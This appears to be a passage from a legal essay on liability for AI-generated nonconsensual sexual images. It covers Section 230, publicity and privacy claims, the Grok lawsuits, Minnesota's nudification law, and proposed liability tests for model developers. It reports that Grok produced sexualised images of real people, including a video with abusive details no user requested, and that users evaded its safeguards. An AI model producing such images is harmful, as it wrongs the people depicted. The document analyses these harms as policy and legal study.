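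The third condition is the hardest to apply. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so more than one party can provide the same content. If the colleague uploads a finished nude to a social network, the network is immune because he alone provided the image, but it may lose that immunity if it helped to create the nude.

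To decide whether a website helped create a user's content, courts look for a material contribution to whatever makes the content unlawful, and editing a post for length does not count. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people seeking a room to state their sex and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them with landlords. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content. But the site was immune for remarks users typed into a blank comments box, because it had not encouraged anything unlawful there.

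Two rulings from 24 March 2026 apply this test to generative AI. In *Bouck*, investors said that Meta's software had written text and made images for fraudulent advertisements. The judge held that, if this was true, Section 230 did not protect Meta, because Meta had created the words, even though the scammers had inspired them. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the same judge dismissed a claim that Facebook had merely shown such advertisements to more people. As Eric Goldman's blog suggests, *Bouck* could mean that Section 230 hardly applies to anything new a model generates.

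The nude fits *Bouck* well. The colleague supplied an innocent photograph and a request, and the software supplied the naked body, which is the part that wrongs the office worker. The developer could correctly answer that she would have no complaint if the colleague hadn't asked for a nude, but a co-creator does not escape responsibility just because the other creator had the idea.

Companies also argue that a model only rearranges what other people put in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also make new sentences from words they have met before. Another argument is that a model is a neutral tool. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for recommending terrorist videos. But the Court decided that case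 under an anti-terrorism statute, not Section 230, and other people had made the videos.

Opinion is against giving model developers immunity under Section 230, although no appellate court seems to have settled the matter. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a hearing that chatbots would not be protected, and that many lawyers agree. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to AI claims early in a case, though judges have to assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Baldocchi, by contrast, writes as if AI services already had the protection.

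Product claims may avoid the issue, because they need not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because it concerned Snap's own design. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court rejected design claims by a man who had met abusive adults on the app as a child, because a safer design would have meant policing what users communicated. An image generator is closer to Snap's feature, since its developer can stop it from undressing people without removing anything another person has posted.

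The argument a plaintiff uses to defeat Section 230 can weaken another part of the case. The *Bouck* investors overcame Section 230 in March by treating the advertisements as Meta's own statements. In June the judge dismissed their case because that theory brought it under a federal securities law that bars such claims under state law. If the office worker argues that a nude is the company's own creation, the company can reply that the First Amendment protects what it creates.

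### The exception for intellectual property

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Depending on where the office worker sues, a court could therefore hold that the colleague alone provided the nude and dismiss the defamation claim, but still allow a publicity claim over the same picture.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided payment and hosting services to websites with stolen photographs of its models. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal law. It reasoned that state laws vary too much for a website to know in advance which ones it had to obey. The publisher lost its right of publicity claim because that right comes from state law.

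The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A shop's security camera had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, without her knowledge, and the picture later appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. By two votes to one, the court held that the exception includes state intellectual property law and that Pennsylvania's publicity statute qualifies.

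*Hepp* follows the statute's wording more closely, since Congress wrote "any law" and used the word "federal" elsewhere in Section 230. But the decision would not help the office worker much. Pennsylvania's publicity statute protects only people whose name or likeness has commercial value, which Hepp's had gained from her career but an office worker's usually lacks.

New York's privacy statute may not qualify for Section 230's intellectual property exception. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023), a federal court held that sections 50 and 51 protect privacy, not property, so the exception did not apply to a model's claim against online retailers. A legislature can prevent this dispute by stating whether the right is intellectual property. The NO FAKES bill introduced in 2025 classed its right as intellectual property for purposes of Section 230. Because that right would be federal, a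 claim should survive even under *CCBill*.

### The lawsuits over Grok

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. Her amended complaint of 3 February has twelve claims, including design defect, defamation, emotional distress, public nuisance, and claims under sections 51 and 52-c (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Elon Musk's xAI sued again*, 2026). She argues that Grok's output is xAI's own creation (Feiner, *Grok undressed the mother of one of Elon Musk’s kids*, 2026).

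The judges in her case have so far dealt mostly with where it should be heard. X's terms direct users to sue in northern Texas. xAI moved her case from state to federal court and sued her in Texas for breaking those terms. The New York federal judge refused her emergency request for an order against xAI and later ordered the case transferred to Texas. According to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026), the judge declined in July to delay the transfer while the plaintiff asked the Second Circuit to intervene.

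In the California class action, *Doe v. X.AI*, the court reached the opposite result. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that Judge Casey Pitts refused in September to pause or transfer the suit. He also let the plaintiffs keep their names secret. The suit began on 23 January with eleven claims, including product liability, negligence, privacy and defamation. It now has four plaintiffs, one of them a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. xAI had argued that the three who use X accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown what each of them saw. The fourth plaintiff does not claim to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child, and those pictures never appeared on X.

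Three Tennessee teenagers filed a separate class action in California on 16 March. They say someone made sexual images of them with another company's app, which ran on xAI's model (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser add that xAI's servers produced what the app's customers asked for (*AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation*). If so, xAI could have refused the requests even though it did not deal with the customers directly.

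Besides negligence and product liability, the teenagers rely on two federal statutes, on child sexual exploitation and trafficking. Under the exploitation statute, each victim can recover $150,000 without proving a loss, but the teenagers must show that xAI itself committed one of the crimes the statute lists. Congress has exempted some trafficking claims from Section 230. The plaintiffs later added Stability AI as a defendant. It releases models for anyone to download, so this case may produce the first ruling on a developer that never saw the user's request. In August another plaintiff alleged that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it generates, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

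xAI has meanwhile sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. This supports its position that users are the wrongdoers, but a court can hold both a user and a company liable for the same injury.

The rulings reported in these suits by September concerned procedure and emergency relief. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects the developer of an image model from liability for a fake sexual image, whether such a model is a product, or whether humiliation is a sufficient injury. Courts also appear not to have decided whether a company "uses" someone's face when its software edits her photograph for a paying customer.

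### A British claim under privacy and data protection law

In June 2026 Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI in the High Court in London. Her lawyers say the case is the first of its kind. She had criticised Grok's images of women in early January, and users then began asking it for images of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes a video made from a television interview that shows a group of men assaulting her. According to her claim, the video includes details that no user requested, such as someone pulling up her clothes. In an American court, such details would be the clearest example of content that no one but xAI provided.

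Asato's first claim is misuse of private information, the English tort which does not require the information to be true. She does not rely on defamation or product liability. Her solicitor told Computer Weekly that the argument will probably be about whether a deepfake is an image of the victim in which she has an expectation of privacy. Moosavian (2026), in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets*, thinks judges could extend the tort step by step to cover intimate deepfakes.

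Her other claim, under data protection law, fits a developer better. The law places duties on a controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. Asato says xAI is the controller because it designed, trained and instructed Grok. Personal data means information relating to an identifiable person. The law requires it to be accurate, which implies that false information can count too. A controller must also have a lawful reason to use the data, take particular care with data about someone's sex life, and build data protection into the design of its systems.

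This approach combines the advantages of several American claims. Asato need not prove that anyone believed the video or that xAI profited from her face, and she can recover for distress without bodily injury. Once she proves a breach that caused damage, xAI must pay compensation unless it shows that it was not in any way responsible. xAI can still argue that it is not the controller of a picture that a user requested. It had not filed a defence when JURIST reported on the case in July.

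Asato also wants an order requiring xAI to delete every copy and take "effective and permanent technical measures" against new images of her. xAI would probably have to keep a digital record of her face to recognise her in a photograph that a stranger uploads, and that record is itself sensitive personal data.

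## Regulating the tool that makes the image

If Asato gets the order she wants, xAI will have to stop Grok from making sexualised pictures of her, but not of anyone else. A legislature can go further and make companies liable for supplying the software, even if nobody finds the user or sees the image.

The main reason to regulate the tool is that lawsuits against individual users cannot keep up with the scale of its use. One of the women who testified in Minnesota said the man who made fakes of her had also made them of more than 80 others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites a figure from RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, of 200 million visits to 16 nudify websites in the first half of 2024.

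The state relies on *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. The Supreme Court observed that when a very large number of people use a product unlawfully, copyright owners may have no practical choice but to sue its distributor. But the Court held the distributors liable because they had promoted their software for copying. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), it had protected the maker of a video recorder because people could also use it lawfully. Image generators also have many lawful uses, and legislatures disagree about how much that should matter.

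### Minnesota's duties

Section 325E.91, from the Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology*, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from allowing a user to access, download or use it to nudify an image. It also prohibits them from nudifying an image on a user's behalf.

Neither prohibition mentions knowledge, recklessness or negligence. A company could argue that it does not "allow" something its terms forbid and its filters try to block. That argument might help under the first prohibition, but the second does not use the word "allow". If Grok undresses a woman in a photo at a user's request, xAI has nudified the photo on the user's behalf, however good its filters are. According to Fortune (2026), xAI objects that the law has no "safe harbor" for companies that try in good faith to prevent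 these images. In its brief, the state defended the lack of a fault requirement.

The law also prohibits anyone, not just the owner, from advertising or promoting a service that nudifies. Legislators had heard that such services advertise on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want". But the ban also covers advertisements that don't mention nudity. If a general image generator can nudify, someone who recommends it for restoring old family photographs may be promoting a prohibited service. A narrower ban on offering or hinting at nudification would cover the slogans but not that recommendation.

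A final clause leaves Section 230 as it is. A state could not override a federal statute anyway, so the clause does not settle whether a developer is immune from liability for what its model produces.

### The exemption for skill

The prohibitions do not apply to a service that requires technical skill from the user to nudify an image. The legislature defined this as a "substantial application" of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement in directing, shaping or controlling the output. The state gives Photoshop as an example of an exempt service. xAI would find it hard to claim the exemption, because it wrote in its complaint that it designed Grok's image tool "so that anyone can use it".

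The exemption depends on what the tool requires, not on what a particular user does. Grok does not qualify just because an artist spends an hour refining a request, since someone else could get a nude in seconds. Photoshop may also be a less secure example than the state suggests, because it now has features that fill part of a picture from a written description. If those features would undress someone on request, Photoshop's maker would need filters just as xAI does.

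Downloadable models are harder to classify. Installing one may take some technical knowledge, but installation does not direct or shape a picture. Training a variant on photographs of one woman comes closer to doing so. Once somebody packages the model as an app with an upload button, people can use it without any skill, and whoever controls the app is liable. The original developer may be liable too if it still "owns or controls" software it has given away and if releasing the model counts as allowing what later users do with it, but the wording leaves both points open.

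### Damages and the $50 billion figure

The person depicted can sue the service for up to three times her actual damages. She can also seek punitive damages, a court order and her legal fees. Actual damages include mental anguish, so she avoids a serious obstacle to product liability claims, where humiliation without physical injury may not be enough. She doesn't have to show that anyone shared the picture, so the office worker could sue over the unshared nude once she learned of it.

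Separately, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. xAI has calculated that 100,000 images could therefore cost it $50 billion:

100,000 × $500,000 = $50,000,000,000

The multiplication is right, but it assumes that each image counts as one use and that a court imposes the maximum penalty every time. The law sets penalties per use but does not define a use. One request may produce several images, and a user may need several attempts to get one. A judge could also impose far less than the maximum. A company still has to consider the worst case. According to the state's brief, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from litigation over Grok and other claims. At the maximum penalty, $500 million would cover 1,000 uses.

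One victim's damages are much smaller than the maximum penalty for a single use. In the California class action, the first plaintiff says that Grok made a picture of her in a bikini, that X took three days to remove it, and that she lost about five hours of work dealing with it (Open Class Actions, *Class Action Filed Against xAI*). If she earns $30 an hour, she lost $150, and Minnesota's law would allow up to three times that, or $450. Most of her claim would have to be for distress. The jury in *Kiesau* awarded $96,000 in compensation, and three times that is $288,000, still well below the maximum penalty.

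The penalty pays for services for crime victims and does not go to her, as Davis and Pampuch (2026) explain in *Nudification technology*, their summary for the Minnesota House.

Penalties above the victim's loss make sense if most victims never sue. Suppose one victim in a thousand sues a nudify app and wins $50,000. The app pays an average of $50 per victim, which it might recover from subscriptions. A penalty for every use could make that business unprofitable. The same maximum penalty is harder to justify for a general service that refuses almost every such request and occasionally makes a mistake.

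### Narrower laws on tools

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, bases liability more on fault. The person depicted in a sexually explicit fake can sue someone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, its making and disclosure. The plaintiff can recover up to $50,000 without proving losses, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

AB 621 can also hold liable the businesses that keep a deepfake pornography service running, such as its web host or payment processor. A business that receives evidence of what the service does has 30 days to stop supplying it, after which the law presumes that the business is aiding the wrongdoing. Covering suppliers makes the law useful against a nudify site whose owner is anonymous or abroad, because the site still needs a way to collect money.

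On 16 January 2026, without waiting for a private lawsuit over Grok, California's attorney general demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of intimate fakes, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

The stalled NO FAKES bill, as introduced in 2025, would cover products and services "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more specifically identified individuals. This test suits a model variant trained on a particular actress, but it fits a nudify app poorly because the app's maker designed it to work on anybody. A legislature that borrows the test for intimate images should leave out the reference to specific individuals.

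In January 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent. The word "designed" clearly covers an app sold for undressing people, but the developer of a general chatbot can reply that it designed the product for other things. The same bill included an offence for image generators "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images. The word "adapted" usefully covers someone who turns an ordinary model into an abusive one.

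The European Union regulates these tools through the AI Act, which already prohibited a short list of practices such as harmful manipulation. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to extend the list to systems that make intimate fakes of identifiable people without their consent, but to exempt systems with effective safety measures against this. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a ban in May and gave companies until December to comply. A rule based on safety measures can apply to a general chatbot without treating every failure as a violation, but someone has to decide how effective the measures must be.

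### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon have tried to hold the same companies liable without a law on tools. On 23 November 2026 they sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies formerly called xAI and now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. Baltimore had already sued in March under its own consumer protection ordinance, seeking penalties and a court order (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

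The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, sets out what each state wants.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks | The companies gave misleading assurances of safety, did not disclose known and significant defects, and acted unconscionably by offering Grok without adequate safeguards |
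| Orders sought | An end to the violations, restitution for consumers, and the return of gains | A permanent injunction and the return of gains |
| Maximum penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

For 100,000 violations, these maximums would total $250 million in Virginia, $2.5 billion in Oregon and $50 billion in Minnesota. But the violations are different, since Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately, none of which is the same as an image.

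The deception claims protect consumers, who may not be the people in the pictures. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) describes the suit as seeking justice for "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X". A person pictured may not have an account and may never have encountered the companies' statements about safety. A company can also avoid a deception claim by promising less. For example, a nudify app that openly offers to undress anyone has not misled its customers about its safeguards.

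Oregon's claim of unconscionable conduct concerns the decision to offer Grok without adequate safeguards, so it does not have that weakness. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the company "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). A court would still have to decide whether a general law on unfair trade covers harm mostly to people who bought nothing.

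The company replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed users who deliberately broke its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, and said it had promptly tightened those safeguards earlier in the year. This reply may help show that any violation was not wilful, but it does not answer the claim that the company overstated its safeguards to consumers. Virginia also says that people could still produce abusive images after the company limited some features to paying users.

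### Three tests for a general-purpose model

These laws suggest three bases for holding the supplier of an image generator liable: the tool's main purpose, what the supplier knew and how well it responded, and the output alone. The choice matters little for a dedicated nudify app, but a great deal for a model that people mostly use for other things.

| Tool | Main purpose | Knowledge and inadequate safeguards | Strict liability for output |
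|---|---|---|---|
| A nudify app | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| A general chatbot that edits photographs | Probably not liable | Liable if the company knew of the problem and did too little | Liable for every nude |
| A general model that anyone can download | Not liable | Depends mostly on precautions before release | Potentially liable for nudes the developer cannot see or stop |
| A downloadable variant made for sexual images of one woman | Its maker is liable | Its maker is liable | Its maker is liable |

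A test based on a tool's main purpose is the easiest for developers to follow, because they can usually tell before release whether the law would cover their product. In a dispute, a court can look at how the company advertised the tool, which features people pay for and what they use it to make. A nudify app should still be covered if its developer adds a background-blurring feature.

The test works poorly for Grok. Fontana and colleagues give a figure of 3% for explicit requests that Grok met, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate gives 65% for sexualised images of any kind, but neither figure establishes what the tool is for. xAI could point to Grok's ordinary uses, and the woman in the bikini edit would probably have no claim against the company.

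If liability depends on knowledge and inadequate safeguards, the plaintiff should be able to meet the knowledge requirement by proving that the company knew people were using its model to make such images. Requiring proof that it knew about the plaintiff's particular image would defeat almost every claim, since usually no one at the company has seen it. xAI must have known about this use of its model by 8 January 2026, when it restricted image generation on X.

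This standard would require a company to test its tool with the requests that abusive users are likely to make, block requests to undress anyone who appears to be real, record failures and correct them quickly. Courts would have to develop the standard case by case unless a regulator published minimum tests. A company might avoid testing so that it could deny knowing about a problem, but a statute can prevent this by treating a failure to run reasonable tests as knowledge.

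The plaintiff would also have trouble with evidence, because only the company has the test results. A legislature could require her to prove that the model made the picture and then require the company to prove that its safeguards were adequate. A careful company could still win, but it would need records of its precautions.

Under strict liability for output, the person depicted needs to prove only that the tool produced the image. This gives the company a reason to keep improving filters that already meet the usual standard, but also a reason to refuse lawful requests. Suppose a service receives a million edit requests from Minnesota in a year, and 10,000 of them ask for unlawful nudes. A filter that stops 99.9% of these lets through 10, which could cost the company $5 million in penalties. If the same filter wrongly refuses 1% of the other requests, it blocks 9,900 lawful edits. The company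 pays no penalty for those refusals, so it will usually prefer a stricter filter.

The law should probably separate compensation from punishment. A hosted service earns money from its image generator and can insure against its failures, so it is reasonable to make it compensate the office worker without proof of fault. Large penalties should require proof that the company knew of the problem and took inadequate precautions. This would keep pressure on xAI without exposing a careful competitor to a $500,000 penalty for one mistake.

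### What Grok changed in Minnesota

Minnesota's law provides some evidence of how a company responds to strict liability. Ticong reports that after the law took effect, xAI disabled nudification for users in the state and added restrictions specific to Minnesota. The company also said that moderation of image-editing prompts from users there had risen by more than 10%.

The changes show that a hosted service can respond quickly. The state makes the same point based on xAI's declaration, which describes nudification as something the company can turn off selectively. But xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere. The increase in moderation could mean that its filters had been missing prohibited edits, that they began to block lawful ones, such as making a man shirtless, or both. The percentage does not show which, so a regulator would also need to know how many of the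 newly blocked requests were lawful.

Restrictions based on the user's location may not fully comply with the law either. A Minnesota court can hear a claim if the plaintiff lives in the state, so a Minnesota woman could try to sue over an edit that a stranger in Texas requested. xAI would argue that Minnesota cannot regulate a service to a customer in Texas. The appeals court put the law on hold in October, so the company has less reason to keep the restrictions while the case continues.

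### Models that anyone can download

The developer of a downloadable model has no equivalent of the switch that xAI used. It cannot identify users in Minnesota, refuse a request or correct copies that people already have. Strict liability for every later nude would therefore mostly affect whether the developer releases the model. That might be acceptable for a model that produces realistic nudes of real people with no further training, but it would be a serious drawback for one that needs extensive changes first.

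A test based on safeguards is more workable if it focuses on what the developer can do before release. The developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, check whether the model will undress people in photographs, and measure how much extra training would restore that ability. A filter that anyone can switch off should not count as a safeguard. After release, the developer can stop distributing a version once it learns of a serious weakness, although this does not remove existing copies.

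Several companies may also share responsibility. The class action by the Tennessee teenagers now covers people whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual content through apps built on Stability AI's models, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. The owner of such an app can refuse an upload or a request, while the model's developer may never see either. The app's owner should therefore be liable for individual images. The developer should be liable if it released a model that it knew, or would have learned from reasonable testing, could easily make such images.
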